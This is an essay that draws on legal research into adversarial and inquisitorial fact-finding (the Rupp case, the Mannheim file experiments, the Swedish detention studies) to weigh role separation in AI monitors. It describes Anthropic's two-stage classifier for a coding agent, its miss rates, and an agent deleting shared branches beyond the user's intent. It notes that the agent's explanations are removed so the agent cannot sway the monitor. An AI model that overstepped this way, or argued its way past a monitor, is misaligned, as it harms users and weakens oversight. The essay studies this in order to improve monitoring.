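# What research on adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding implies for AI oversight roles

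## Two ways of finding facts, and the roles in an AI oversight pipeline

Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure are the two main ways a court establishes what happened. In adversarial procedure, two opposed parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral person decides. In inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker, or an official serving the court, directs the search for evidence. The United States and the United Kingdom mostly use adversarial procedure, while Germany and France mostly use inquisitorial procedure. The distinction also applies outside law, wherever someone has to look into a suspicion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, found that volunteer moderators on the chat platform Discord mostly work in the inquisitorial way, collecting the evidence on a user's complaint and then ruling on the complaint themselves.

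Companies that use AI models to watch other AI models must also choose whether the watching model should both raise a suspicion and rule on it, or whether to split the two jobs. Whether splitting them makes rulings more accurate is partly an empirical question, and researchers began testing it on people long before they could test it on machines. In *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, Crombag (2003) asks whether the two legal systems differ in substance or only in form, and cites experiments that John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published in 1975. Thibaut and Walker claimed, based on those experiments, that adversarial procedure is better at establishing facts.

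### One case in two courts

In October 2001 a Bavarian farmer, Rudolf Rupp, drove away drunk from the bar of his local sports club and disappeared. *Comparing Injustices* (Grunewald, 2014) recounts the case. Police searched the farm in January 2004 and found no trace of blood. They questioned Rupp's wife, his two daughters and the elder daughter's fiancé, none of whom had an IQ above 70, and all four confessed to killing him. They said they had bludgeoned him, cut up his body in the basement and fed it to the dogs. The prosecutor charged all four with manslaughter, although there was no physical evidence. Once they had lawyers, they retracted their confessions, but the court still convicted them and sentenced the wife and the fiancé to eight and a half years in prison. In March 2009 firefighters pulled Rupp's Mercedes out of the Danube with his intact body behind the wheel.

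Under German law, the prosecution office investigates a case like this and must look for exonerating as well as incriminating facts. If it decides to charge, it sends the court an indictment and the prosecution file, which is the written record of the investigation. The court that will try the case reviews the file, may order more evidence, and opens the trial only if it finds sufficient grounds to suspect the accused. At trial, the presiding judge runs the hearing and questions the defendant and the witnesses, and the prosecutor and the defence may add questions. The court must also pursue every relevant fact, even if neither side asks it to.

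The same law is meant to limit the file's influence on the verdict. The court must base its verdict on what happened at the hearing, and as a rule it must hear eyewitnesses in person instead of reading out the police record. German researchers have tested by experiment whether judges who have read a file can disregard it.

If the same four people had stood trial in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, the jurors would have started without the file. Under the 2020 version of the rule headed *Procedure on plea of not guilty*, the court tells the jurors what the charges are and that they must decide after hearing the evidence, and the prosecutor may then outline the case. The judge also warns them not to do their own research, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Each side calls its witnesses and cross-examines the other's. In the Court of Appeal's 2018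 judgment *Inns, Regina v*, Lord Justice Singh described the judge as a "neutral umpire" and the jury as the only finder of fact. An American jury trial has the same basic structure.

A jury might still have convicted the Rupp family. Unless the judge had excluded the confessions, the jurors would have heard them too, and a detailed confession is hard to rebut. Grunewald thinks neither system is superior. In his view, the German system is better designed to filter out the innocent but may be more prone to tunnel vision. He also notes that nobody knows how many wrongful convictions Germany has. The Rupp case illustrates how a procedure can fail, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

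Real systems also mix the two approaches, as both Grunewald and Wang and colleagues stress. German defence lawyers can apply for further evidence, which the court may refuse only on listed grounds, and if both sides ask, they examine the witnesses they have named in place of the presiding judge. An English judge may question witnesses to help the jury. Most English criminal cases are decided without a jury. The Open University's *Myths in law* points out that magistrates, who sit without a jury, deal with almost all criminal cases, and that most defendants in the Crown Court plead guilty. The British government had planned to curb jury trials further, for cases where the likely sentence was under three years, but dropped the plan in October 2026, when nearly 81,000 cases were awaiting a jury (The Irish Times, *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash*, 2026).

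### Five jobs, and one model that does most of them

Because these systems are so mixed, calling one adversarial or inquisitorial predicts little about it. It is more useful to divide fact-finding into jobs and ask who does each one. Someone has to accuse, search for evidence, present it and judge, and in many systems someone can also review the judgment.

The same jobs exist when the suspect is an AI model. A coding agent is a model that writes and runs commands for a programmer. Suppose a user asks one to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names, and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A second model reads the agent's log, flags the delete command as suspicious, and then rules on whether the suspicion is correct. The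 agent's actions are adapted from a real incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains how the company checks its own coding agent.

| Job | The Rupp case in Germany | A Crown Court jury trial | One model checking a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse | Prosecution office | Prosecutor | The model flags a step |
| Search | Police and prosecution office, then the court | Each side for itself | The same model looks through the log |
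| Present | Presiding judge, with questions from both sides | Prosecution and defence lawyers | The same model, in its own reasoning |
| Judge | The court that opened the trial | Jury | The same model |
| Review | Higher court, or a new trial | Court of Appeal | A person, another model or nobody |

In the last column, the accuser (whoever first reports the suspected fault) is also the AI judge (the model that rules on it). Role separation would mean giving accusation and judgment to different models, or at least having the same model judge in a fresh context, a new session with none of the earlier conversation.

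Anthropic's real system sits somewhere in between. A first stage reads each risky action and answers yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage of the same classifier reasons at length about the same input. Only the final instruction differs, so the second stage apparently gets no written accusation from the first. The classifier does little searching, because it sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent has no defence either, because Anthropic removes its explanations so that it cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. Review happens when a person takes over, after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

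Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company made this arrangement the standard setting for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. Before that, the company planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions. Human testers approving commands by hand caught 13.6% of the planted commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

### Two kinds of error

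An AI judge ruling on the delete command can raise a false alarm, by upholding a suspicion about an innocent step, or miss a bad step, by clearing or overlooking it. The number of each error depends on two properties of the judge that are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the judge tells bad steps from innocent ones, regardless of how strict it is. The threshold is how much evidence it requires before upholding a suspicion. The invented counts below are for three AI judges that each rule on the same 100 bad steps and 900 innocent ones.

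| AI judge | Bad steps upheld | Misses | False alarms | Innocent steps cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| Same discrimination, strict threshold | 56 | 44 | 9 | 891 |
| Better discrimination | 80 | 20 | 9 | 891 |

A lenient threshold here means one that can be met with little evidence. The second, strict AI judge makes 36 fewer false alarms than the first but 24 more misses, only because its threshold requires more evidence; it is no better at reading logs. The third has as few misses as the first and as few false alarms as the second, a result that neither of them could have reached by changing its threshold.

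Psychologists often measure discrimination with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of bad items upheld) − z(share of innocent items upheld)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The first two AI judges both score about 2.5 and the third about 3.2. The measure assumes that the evidence on bad items and on innocent items follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real data. Still, it guards against the common mistake of counting only false alarms, which makes a new procedure look like an improvement when it has merely made the judge stricter. Where the threshold should lie depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

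Anthropic's published figures show the problem. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones, all from real sessions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage sees only flagged actions and can only confirm or clear them, so it could not have added false alarms or reduced misses. Some of the change therefore comes from a stricter standard for blocking. But d′, calculated from these figures, also rises from about 2.9 to about 3.6, which suggests that the careful second look improved discrimination too. This is encouraging, but 17% of 52 is only nine actions, so a few different rulings would change the estimate considerably.

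### When prior knowledge is bias

A judge who has read the file starts the trial with a belief about the case, and so does an AI judge that has been told of a flag. This is not a fault in itself, because prior knowledge is sound evidence if it is relevant and the judge weighs it properly and counts it only once. Courts sometimes exclude informative facts, such as evidence that the police obtained illegally, to protect rights rather than to make the verdict more accurate.

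The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if the accused is innocent. If a judge starts at even odds (1 to 1) and reads a file with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds of guilt become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Being 80% sure of guilt when the trial begins does not by itself make this judge biased, because any careful reader should reach the same conclusion from the file.

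At the trial, a police officer describes the confession that the judge has already read. This adds no new evidence, so the judge's confidence should stay at 80%. If the judge treats the testimony as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, they become 16 to 1, or 94%. With a threshold of 90%, this mistake alone turns an acquittal into a conviction. But 94% would have been correct if the trial had produced a separate piece of evidence of the same strength, so we can't detect the error from the judge's final confidence without knowing where each piece of evidence came from. The four Rupp confessions raise the same problem. If the suspects took their details from the same interrogators, the four confessions together are worth little more than one.

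An AI judge risks counting the same evidence twice, once in the accuser's flag and once in the log. A flag from Anthropic's first stage is about eleven times as likely on a dangerous action as on an ordinary one (93.4% against 8.5%), so it would be informative to someone who could not see the log. Even then, if one action in a thousand were dangerous, a flagged action would have only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. For an AI judge that reads the same log as the accuser, the flag is largely a summary of that log, and giving both full weight repeats the mistake of the judge in the courtroom. The flag adds information only if the accuser had access to material that the AI judge lacks, or if the two tend to make different mistakes in reading the log.

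A judge who counts everything only once can still weigh new evidence wrongly. Suppose a new witness at trial gives an account that favours innocence 4 to 1. That should cancel the file and bring the judge back to even odds. But a judge who is already fairly sure of guilt may find the witness muddled and treat the account as favouring innocence only 2 to 1, which leaves the odds of guilt at 2 to 1, or 67%. This is a form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, weighing or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It is harder to correct than double counting, which a judge can avoid by keeping track of which testimony repeats the file. Keeping track doesn't help when the earlier belief changes how strong each new item seems. A judge who never saw the file avoids both problems but misses anything in it that the trial does not bring out.

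The later history of the Rupp case looks like distorted weighing, although nobody can prove it from the outside. When Rupp's body was found whole in the river, the defence asked for a new trial. The court at first refused, mainly because the confessions might be false about the disposal of the body but still true about the killing. People do lie about details, but the suspects had given detailed accounts of a dismemberment that never took place, and that should have lowered anyone's confidence in the rest of their confessions. A higher Bavarian court ordered the new trial, and all four defendants were acquitted. Even then, Grunewald reports, the judges said they were persuaded that one or more of the defendants had been involved in Rupp's death.

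## Judges who read the prosecution file before the trial

Under German law, judges who have read the prosecution file are expected to base their verdict on the hearing alone. In the 1980s Bernd Schünemann, a criminal law scholar, ran experiments at the University of Mannheim to test whether judges can do this. He expected, based on social psychology, that they could not.

### From dissonance to inertia

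The theory behind the experiments is cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Barton explains it step by step in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, a 1992 talk to defence lawyers about when to ask a court for further evidence.

Festinger's theory deals with cognitions, which include opinions, beliefs and pieces of knowledge. Two cognitions are dissonant if, considered on their own, the opposite of one follows from the other. Someone who smokes thirty cigarettes a day to feel well, but knows that smoking is unhealthy, holds two dissonant cognitions. Dissonance is unpleasant, so people try to reduce it. They can add beliefs that fit, ignore or forget the ones that don't, or replace one belief with another.

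Schünemann applied this to a judge who has concluded from the file that the accused is probably guilty, and who therefore expects the next witness to incriminate the accused. If the witness clears the accused instead, the judge may decide that the witness is not credible, decide that the testimony hardly matters because other witnesses incriminate the accused well enough, or stop believing that the accused is guilty.

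The outcome depends largely on how hard each belief is to change, and a belief is harder to change when it fits with many others. People also prefer the change that takes the least effort. After a judge has read a whole file, the belief in guilt fits with dozens of details, while very little supports the honesty of a stranger in the witness box, so it is usually easier to doubt the witness. The court that at first refused the Rupp family a new trial may have made a similar choice.

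Schünemann calls this result the inertia effect. Once people have a hypothesis, even a tentative one, they tend to overrate new evidence that fits it and underrate evidence against it. According to Schünemann, a judge who believes the defendant is guilty after reading the file will drop that belief only if the exonerating evidence is exceptionally strong.

The inertia effect is the claim that reading the file first distorts how a judge weighs the trial evidence. A higher conviction rate does not prove this, because a judge who simply treats the file as evidence, or counts it twice, will also convict more often. But that judge has no reason to remember the witnesses differently or rate their credibility differently. The Mannheim experiments measured some of these differences as well as verdicts.

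### Two files and one trial

In one experiment with 45 judges, some received an incriminating investigation file and the others received an ambiguous one. They stated in writing whether they would open the trial. All of them then read the same trial record, which was meant to leave the verdict open.

The judges with the incriminating file were more likely to open the trial. They were also more likely to convict and felt surer of their decisions, although both groups had read the same evidence from the hearing. Barton gives no conviction rates for this experiment, so the size of the difference in convictions is unclear.

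It is also unclear how the file produced the difference. By Bayes' rule, perfectly balanced evidence should leave each judge as sure of guilt as before. The two groups could therefore have reached different verdicts even if every judge had weighed the evidence at the hearing correctly. In that case, the result would show only that judges who had read the file failed to set it aside, not that they misjudged the hearing.

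### A surprise witness for the defence

Wolfgang Bandilla, who worked with Schünemann, reported two more experiments in a 1986 doctoral thesis. In one of them, 34 trainee lawyers read the same investigation file and then the record of a disputed trial. For one group, the record ended with the defence unexpectedly calling another witness, who accused the prosecution's witnesses of lying and of plotting against the accused.

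The conviction rate was 80% among trainees who read this testimony and 68% among those who did not. The defence witness seemed to have hurt the accused's case, and Barton compares such convictions to illnesses that doctors cause.

The groups were too small to support that conclusion. Barton doesn't give their sizes, but with 34 trainees in total, the two percentages are only possible if 12 of 15 convicted in one group and 13 of 19 in the other. If the witness had made no difference, chance would still have given the witness group a lead at least this large in about 36% of such experiments. The lead would have disappeared if two of the 12 who convicted had acquitted. The results are even compatible with the witness lowering the conviction rate by 15 percentage points.

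The credibility ratings are more informative. The trainees who had read the surprise testimony rated the main prosecution witnesses as significantly more credible than the other group did. This is odd because an accusation of perjury should normally lower a witness's credibility or leave it unchanged. Prior knowledge from the file can't explain the difference, since both groups had read it.

However, the weakness of the defence evidence could also explain this result. The witnesses in the case were prison inmates, and Barton describes the defence witness as a problematic character witness. If the defence produces only a late and far-fetched story about a plot, a sensible reader might conclude that it has nothing better and trust the prosecution more. To rule this out, an experiment needs a group that hears the same defence witness without having read the file.

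### With the file and without it

Bandilla's other experiment had such a group. In a computer simulation, 35 judges and prosecutors worked through a long trial record. Some had received the complete investigation file a few days earlier, while the rest started the trial knowing nothing about the case. Towards the end, a defence witness appeared who surprised those who had read the file, whereas the others had not known about any of the witnesses in advance.

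Everyone who had read the file convicted. Barton reports that this rate was significantly higher than in the group without the file, but gives no figure for that group. If the two groups were about equal in size, at least four or five people in the group without the file must have acquitted for the difference to be statistically significant.

The file readers also remembered the defence witness's testimony less well, and attributed statements to him that he had never made. *A Teoria da Dissonância Cognitiva e a Imparcialidade do Juiz* (Cabral and Araújo, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that participants who knew the file answered about 60% of the questions about the testimony correctly, against about 70% for those who did not. The file readers remembered the incriminating information, which they already knew from the file, but hardly anything that helped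 the defence.

This forgetting is the best evidence for the inertia effect in the Mannheim work, because a judge who merely gives the file too much weight has no reason to forget what the defence witness said. Another possible explanation is that people who have read two long accounts of the same events confuse them, whichever side the accounts favour. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a file that favours the accused. If the inertia explanation is right, those participants should forget the incriminating testimony instead.

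Schünemann also looked at questioning. According to Cabral and Araújo, participants who could question the witnesses themselves paid closer attention, and the ones who had not read the file remembered the most. File readers who went on to convict asked the most questions. Schünemann concluded that they were looking for confirmation. The number of questions alone does not show that, because judges also learn from a file what there is to ask about. It would help to know whether the questions invited answers in the accused's favour.

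Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, concluded that the best arrangement was a judge who actively runs the trial but knows nothing about the case beforehand, which fits neither traditional system. If they are right, the usual comparison of the two systems mixes up who asks the questions with what the decision-maker has already read.

### Do judges follow the prosecutor?

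Schünemann also claimed that judges align themselves with prosecutors, which he called a *Schulterschluss*, a closing of ranks. *O juiz penal e a teoria da dissonância cognitiva* quotes, in Portuguese, his conclusion that judges' whole handling of information is distorted in favour of the file's picture of the offence and the prosecutor's assessment of it.

The experiments described so far do not show that the prosecutor's opinion has its own influence. An incriminating file contains evidence of guilt, and in a real case it reaches the court with an indictment, so the evidence and the prosecutor's opinion both point toward guilt. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to keep the evidence the same and change only the prosecutor's recommendation.

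Schünemann also compared the sentences courts imposed with those prosecutors had requested. Close agreement is hard to interpret, because judges and prosecutors may both know the usual sentence for the offence. It would be more telling if courts stayed close to the prosecutor's request and far from the defence's when both were equally reasonable, but someone would first have to decide which requests were reasonable.

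In AI oversight too, an AI judge that receives a flag together with the log may be influenced by the evidence the accuser selected, or by the mere fact that the accuser thinks something is wrong. Removing the accuser's opinion would help with the second problem but would not change which evidence the accuser selected.

### Where Barton expects the effect to be weak

Barton found the experiments convincing but did not think they applied to every trial, because he thought the effect depended on ambiguous evidence. If reliable forensic evidence settles the matter, a judge has little room to misperceive it. Schünemann attributed the failure of an earlier experiment of his to evidence that had not been truly balanced.

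That explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If an experiment that finds an effect supports the theory, while one that finds nothing is counted as badly balanced, no result can count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the balance separately, for example by asking people who don't know the hypothesis to judge the trial record beforehand.

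The credibility of the witnesses also matters. The prison inmates in Bandilla's case were easy to disbelieve, so participants had a lot of freedom to choose whom to trust. Barton also limits the finding to questions of fact, such as whether the accused committed the act. He suspects that judges are more willing to wait for the hearing before making up their minds about sentencing, which often involves predicting what an offender will do.

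His objection about panels is probably the most important in practice. Serious cases in Germany go to a panel that includes lay judges, and usually only a minority of its members have read the file. The lay judges also take no part in the decision to open the trial, so the inertia effect can influence them only indirectly, for instance if they assume that a professional colleague who found sufficient suspicion must have had good reasons. A panel might weaken the file's influence, or the members who know the file might dominate the discussion. The Mannheim participants gave their verdicts as individuals, so the experiments don't show which is more common.

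Barton advised defence lawyers to present exonerating evidence early, if possible before the trial begins. He mentions the trial of a Turkish woman accused of killing her husband together with two of their daughters. On the 27th day, after the closing speeches, the court agreed to hear an ethnologist for the defence. A journalist who followed the trial thought the judges had made up their minds long before, and the woman received a life sentence. The case illustrates Barton's point but does not prove it, since nobody knows what the court would have decided if the ethnologist had testified on the first day.

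Barton also had to address research that points the other way. In some experiments, the side that speaks last has an advantage, which psychologists call a recency effect. Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues looked for this effect among Swiss criminal judges in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?* (2008). They sent all 1,831 judges a film of a fictional hit-and-run trial, in which an expert incriminated the driver and two witnesses exonerated him, and varied the order of the three. Only 208 judges replied, and 83% of those who gave a verdict acquitted.

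One exonerating witness, who had seen the accident, helped the accused more when he appeared later (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 4% of the time). The other, who provided an alibi, seemed to help more when he appeared earlier, but not significantly (p = 0.09). The expert's position made no detectable difference. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that late evidence counts for more, but this is weak support for a general rule, because only one of the three results was significant and another leaned the opposite way.

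Even a solid recency effect would be consistent with Schünemann's findings, because the Swiss judges had no file and so no detailed picture of the case before the first witness spoke. Both effects could also occur together. Late evidence might be fresher in a judge's memory, but a judge who already believes the defendant is guilty might still discount it.

### What later studies of suspicion found

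Later researchers have criticised the Mannheim studies for their small samples. Two newer experiments tested more professionals, but neither repeated Bandilla's comparison between judges who had the file and judges who did not.

In *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, Rassin (2020) gave 105 Dutch criminal judges a ten-page file about a street assault. Every judge's file contained a confession and several incriminating statements, but also the report of an eyewitness who had failed to pick out the suspect from photographs. The file had two versions, which differed in details with no legal bearing on guilt. In the unfriendly version, the victim's injuries were permanent, and the suspect was a psychopath with earlier convictions for assault and an untrustworthy face. In the friendly version, the injuries were mild, and the suspect had a trustworthy face, no psychiatric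 complaints and only one childhood offence, for damaging property.

The conviction rate was 32% among judges who read the friendly version and 62% among those who read the unfriendly one. This gap is much harder to attribute to chance than the one among Bandilla's trainees, although with a sample of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 percentage points. Rassin changed several details at once, and the friendly version also presented the exonerating evidence earlier, so we can't tell which differences mattered. The criminal record is a special case because past violence helps predict future violence, even if a judge may not treat it as proof.

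Rassin then let the judges choose further investigations from a list of 18, half of which he classed as incriminating and half as exonerating. Judges with the unfriendly version chose more incriminating investigations, 2.67 on average against 1.98. He interprets this as a sign of confirmation bias. But about two fifths of the difference comes from a single item, a search for the suspect's DNA on the clothes of the victim and his girlfriend. Rassin counts that item as incriminating, although the result could also raise doubts about the suspect's guilt.

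On another, more persuasive item, 56% of the judges with the friendly version said someone should check that the police had interrogated the suspect properly, compared with 33% of those with the unfriendly version. This check was important because the file contained a confession, and it is the one that could have helped the Rupp family.

Rassin lists other possible causes besides dissonance. People may want to appear consistent, or they may regard acquitting a dangerous criminal as the worst mistake they could make. They may also look for whatever the question suggests, so that someone who asks whether the suspect is guilty looks for signs of guilt. This last cause is the easiest to imagine in an AI system because it requires no discomfort and no commitment to an earlier view.

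A German experiment from 2022 tested more directly how 143 judges and prosecutors, most of them early in their careers, weighed new evidence. All of them read about a badly injured victim whose father was under suspicion, and then read a witness report that supported the suspicion. A second witness had heard the attacker's voice. In one version this witness recognised it as the father's, and in the other the witness said it sounded much too young. Both versions described the witness and the circumstances in the same way.

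The participants rated the reliability of this testimony, the trustworthiness of the witness and the conditions under which the witness had heard the attacker. Only the rating of the conditions differed significantly. It was lower when the testimony contradicted the suspicion, but the effect was small, and a test of all three ratings together found no significant difference. Chance would be a reasonable explanation for this result if it were the only one.

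The same researchers repeated the experiment with 519 students. When the testimony didn't fit, the students again rated the conditions as worse (4.87 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.62 when it did) and found the testimony slightly less reliable. The larger sample makes it likely that the effect is real, though it is still small. Law students and other students did not differ noticeably.

One finding from the student experiment counts against Schünemann's theory. Some students read an incriminating witness report before the critical testimony, while others read only the description of the case. If a belief becomes harder to give up as more evidence supports it, the students with the extra report should have been more biased. The researchers found no such difference. They expect larger effects in court, because real judges have more at stake than people filling in a questionnaire and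 early mistakes can accumulate on the way to a verdict. This seems plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

### How strong the evidence is

The six experiments asked different questions, and only one of them bears directly on whether a judge should read the file.

| Experiment | Participants | What differed | File against no file? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannheim, two files | 45 judges | Incriminating or ambiguous file | No | More convictions after the incriminating file |
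| Mannheim, surprise witness | 34 trainee lawyers | An extra defence witness | No, all had the file | 80% convicted with the witness, 68% without |
| Mannheim, file or no file | 35 judges and prosecutors | Whether they had the file | Yes | All file readers convicted, and they remembered the defence witness less well |
| Kuhn and colleagues | 208 Swiss judges | Order of the witnesses | No, none had a file | One of three witnesses helped the accused more when heard later |
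| Rassin | 105 Dutch judges | Legally irrelevant details in the file | No, all had a file | 62% convicted with the unfriendly file, 32% with the friendly one |
| German experiment, 2022 | 143 judges and prosecutors | Whether new testimony fitted the suspicion | No | Small effect on one of three ratings |

The direct test therefore rests on 35 people and a single case. According to a calculation in the 2022 experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups requires 128 participants. With 35, the chance is about 30%. Small experiments usually produce significant results only when the observed difference happens to be large, so the Mannheim figures probably exaggerate the effect even if it is real. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger replication.

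The small effect in the 2022 experiment does not refute the Mannheim result. Its participants read a short case description and rated a witness, whereas Bandilla's read a complete file, followed a long trial and gave a verdict. A small distortion in how a judge rates each witness could add up over a trial with twenty witnesses, or it could disappear when the judge discusses the case with colleagues.

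None of these experiments measured accuracy, and a larger sample would not fix that, because the invented cases had no true answer. Suppose that judges without the file hear 100 close cases, half of them with guilty defendants, and convict 25 of the guilty and 15 of the innocent. With the file, their conviction rate rises from 40% to 70%. If they now convict 40 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent, their ability to tell the two apart (d′) has hardly changed, going from about 0.5 to 0.6, and the file has mainly lowered their threshold for convicting. If they instead convict 37 of the guilty and 33 of the innocent, d′ falls to about 0.2, and the file has made them much worse at telling the two apart. Readers cannot tell which of these happened from a study that reports only conviction rates.

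Experimenters also hand out incriminating files at random, so the files carry no information about who is guilty. If real prosecutors' files are more incriminating when the defendant is guilty, some of the extra convictions would be correct. Court records can't settle whether this happens, because nobody knows how many of the verdicts in them are wrong.

An incriminating file probably leads judges to convict more often when the evidence at trial is ambiguous. Bandilla's memory results and the 2022 ratings moderately support the idea that prior suspicion also distorts how people take in new evidence. Researchers do not yet know whether judges who read the file make more mistakes overall. To find out, they would need a large set of cases, with both guilty and innocent defendants, in which they know the truth. Such cases are hard to build for human judges but much easier for AI judges, because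 researchers can plant the faults themselves.

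## Judges and officials who have already ruled against the suspect

A judge who orders a suspect's detention acts on a suspicion that another judge may only have read about in the prosecution file. Both may know the same facts, so if they later reach different verdicts, something about making the order must be responsible. Festinger's theory of dissonance predicts such a difference, because acquitting someone after keeping that person in jail for months is uncomfortable, and a judge can avoid the discomfort by finding the evidence convincing.

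The source of the bias matters when deciding whether to give the later decision to a new judge. If the bias comes from having made the earlier decision, a new judge will be free of it, even one who knows what the first judge decided. If it comes from knowing about the suspicion, a new judge who hears of the detention will be as biased as the first.

### Judges who ordered the detention

In a Swedish experiment published in 2019, 64 judges read eight criminal cases. In some, the judge decided whether to detain the defendant before trial, and in the others the judge learned a colleague's decision. The judges then rated the defendant's trustworthiness, each piece of evidence and the evidence as a whole, and gave a verdict.

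Judges found detained defendants less trustworthy overall. When they had ordered the detention themselves, they also rated the incriminating evidence and the total evidence as stronger, and were more likely to convict, than when a colleague had ordered it. This looks like good support for having a different judge decide guilt after a detention order.

The comparison has a problem, though, because researchers can randomly assign what a colleague decided but not what the judge decides. Suppose half of all judges find a case strong, would order detention, and would convict 60% of the time. The other half find it weak, would release the defendant, and would convict 20% of the time. The judges who order detention all come from the first half, so 60% of them convict. The judges who are told that a colleague ordered it come from both halves, so 40% of them convict. The gap is 20 percentage points,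 even though ordering detention changed no judge's mind.

An experimenter could avoid this problem by privately asking every judge whether to detain the suspect, then choosing at random which judges' decisions take effect. Among the judges who wanted detention, comparing those who were chosen with those who were not would show the effect of making the order.

Handing the case to a new judge would reduce convictions under either explanation. It would remove the first judge's bias if there was one. If the first judge merely found the case strong, it would add a second opinion, which is useful as long as the two judges don't tend to make the same mistakes.

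The researchers also tested a simpler remedy on 80 law students. Some rated each piece of evidence separately before rating the evidence as a whole, while the rest rated only the whole. The first group considered the total evidence weaker but was no less likely to convict. The researchers concluded that changing the decision-maker has more potential than structuring the evaluation, because a change of judge was associated with different verdicts, while the structure affected only the ratings.

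This ranking is tentative because it compares an experiment on judges with a separate one on students, and a null result from 80 students does not rule out a modest effect on verdicts. The two remedies can be combined, since a new judge can also rate the evidence item by item.

### Police officers planning an interrogation

The same research group had already tried a similar design on the police. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018) gave 60 Swedish officers twelve one-page cases each, which they had tested beforehand to make sure that about half of people would apprehend the suspect. The officers decided whether to apprehend the suspect in four cases, were told a colleague's decision in another four, and were told a prosecutor's decision in the remaining four.

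The officers then wrote six questions for the suspect. Raters who did not know what each officer had decided scored the questions from 1 (assumes innocence) to 7 (assumes guilt), with 4 as neutral. "Can you please tell me what happened before the police arrived?" counted as neutral. "Why did you point a gun at the plaintiff?" assumed guilt, because the suspect denied having pointed one.

| Who decided | Suspect apprehended | Suspect not apprehended | Difference |
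|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 5.30 | 4.22 | 1.08 |
| A colleague | 5.17 | 4.47 | 0.70 |
| A prosecutor | 5.22 | 4.57 | 0.65 |

Whether the suspect had been apprehended had a large effect on the officers' questions (r = .59; psychologists usually call .5 large). Who had made that decision had a much smaller effect (r = .25), and the follow-up comparisons between deciders were not significant. When somebody else had decided, the difference between questions to apprehended and non-apprehended suspects was still nearly two thirds as large as when the officers decided themselves. Somebody else's decisions were set in advance, so the officers' own opinions of the cases cannot explain the difference that remained.

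Surprisingly, the table also shows that officers questioned suspects they had apprehended almost exactly as they questioned suspects others had apprehended. Most of the extra difference comes from the suspects they had let go, whom they questioned more gently. If commitment to an earlier decision explains this, it seems to have helped the people the officers had released more than it hurt those they had apprehended.

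Trust followed a different pattern. After the questions, the officers learned whether the suspect denied or confessed, and rated how believable the statement was from 1 to 7. They gave 2.83 to suspects they had apprehended and 3.66 to those they had let go. When a colleague had made the decision, the ratings were nearly equal (3.22 and 3.30). The officer's own decision does seem to matter here, but the selection problem is also most serious here, because an officer who finds a suspect believable has a good reason not to apprehend them.

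Lidén and colleagues checked for selection effects by testing whether the officers had chosen to apprehend in cases that tended to draw accusing questions from everyone, and found that they hadn't. But this test covers only differences between cases, so it would not detect selection that arises when two officers read the same ambiguous case differently.

The officers also picked six questions from a list of twelve, of which half were neutral and half assumed guilt. Apprehension made no detectable difference to their choices. In another experiment, 30 psychology students wrote their own questions and 30 others used the list. The students with the list scored much lower on presuming guilt (r = .86), and it did not matter who had decided to apprehend. The researchers therefore ranked the list above a change of officer, the opposite of the ranking in the judge study.

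The size of that effect is misleading because part of it comes from the scoring. Six neutral questions scored 3 if the student wrote them but 0 if the student picked them from the list. A better comparison is within each group, where apprehension raised the score of the written questions from 3.56 to 4.69 but barely changed the score of the chosen ones (2.36 and 2.42). This suggests that the list does protect against the suspicion, perhaps because somebody with no suspicion had already written the neutral questions.

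Lidén and colleagues think the list works by reducing mental effort. It is hard to write a good question while checking that it isn't leading, and students with the list finished in 45 minutes on average, compared with 109 for the others. The researchers also take the weak effect of changing the officer as a sign that protecting self-esteem is not the main cause of the bias. This matters for AI judges, which may defend their earlier answers without having any self-esteem to protect.

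The two rankings don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ. A list can supply the questions an officer would otherwise have to come up with, but rating the evidence in pieces still leaves the same judge to decide how much it proves.

### What somebody else's ruling reveals

Most of the effect on the officers' questions remained when another person had made the decision. This influence may have been reasonable, because a colleague who apprehends a suspect may know something that is missing from the summary.

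Another experiment tested this kind of inference by having people read about a criminal case in which the defendant either had or had not been detained. Some got no explanation. Others learned that a fixed rule applied to everyone accused of that type of crime, so the detention revealed nothing about this defendant. Unexplained detention made people more willing to convict, but detention under the rule had little or no effect. In their comments, participants reasoned that an unexplained detention might reflect information they had not seen, such as a criminal record.

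That reasoning is sensible, although a court may have forbidden them to use the record. But if the second judge has all the same papers as the first, the first judge's order adds little information. The same is true of a flag from an accuser that read the same log as the judge.

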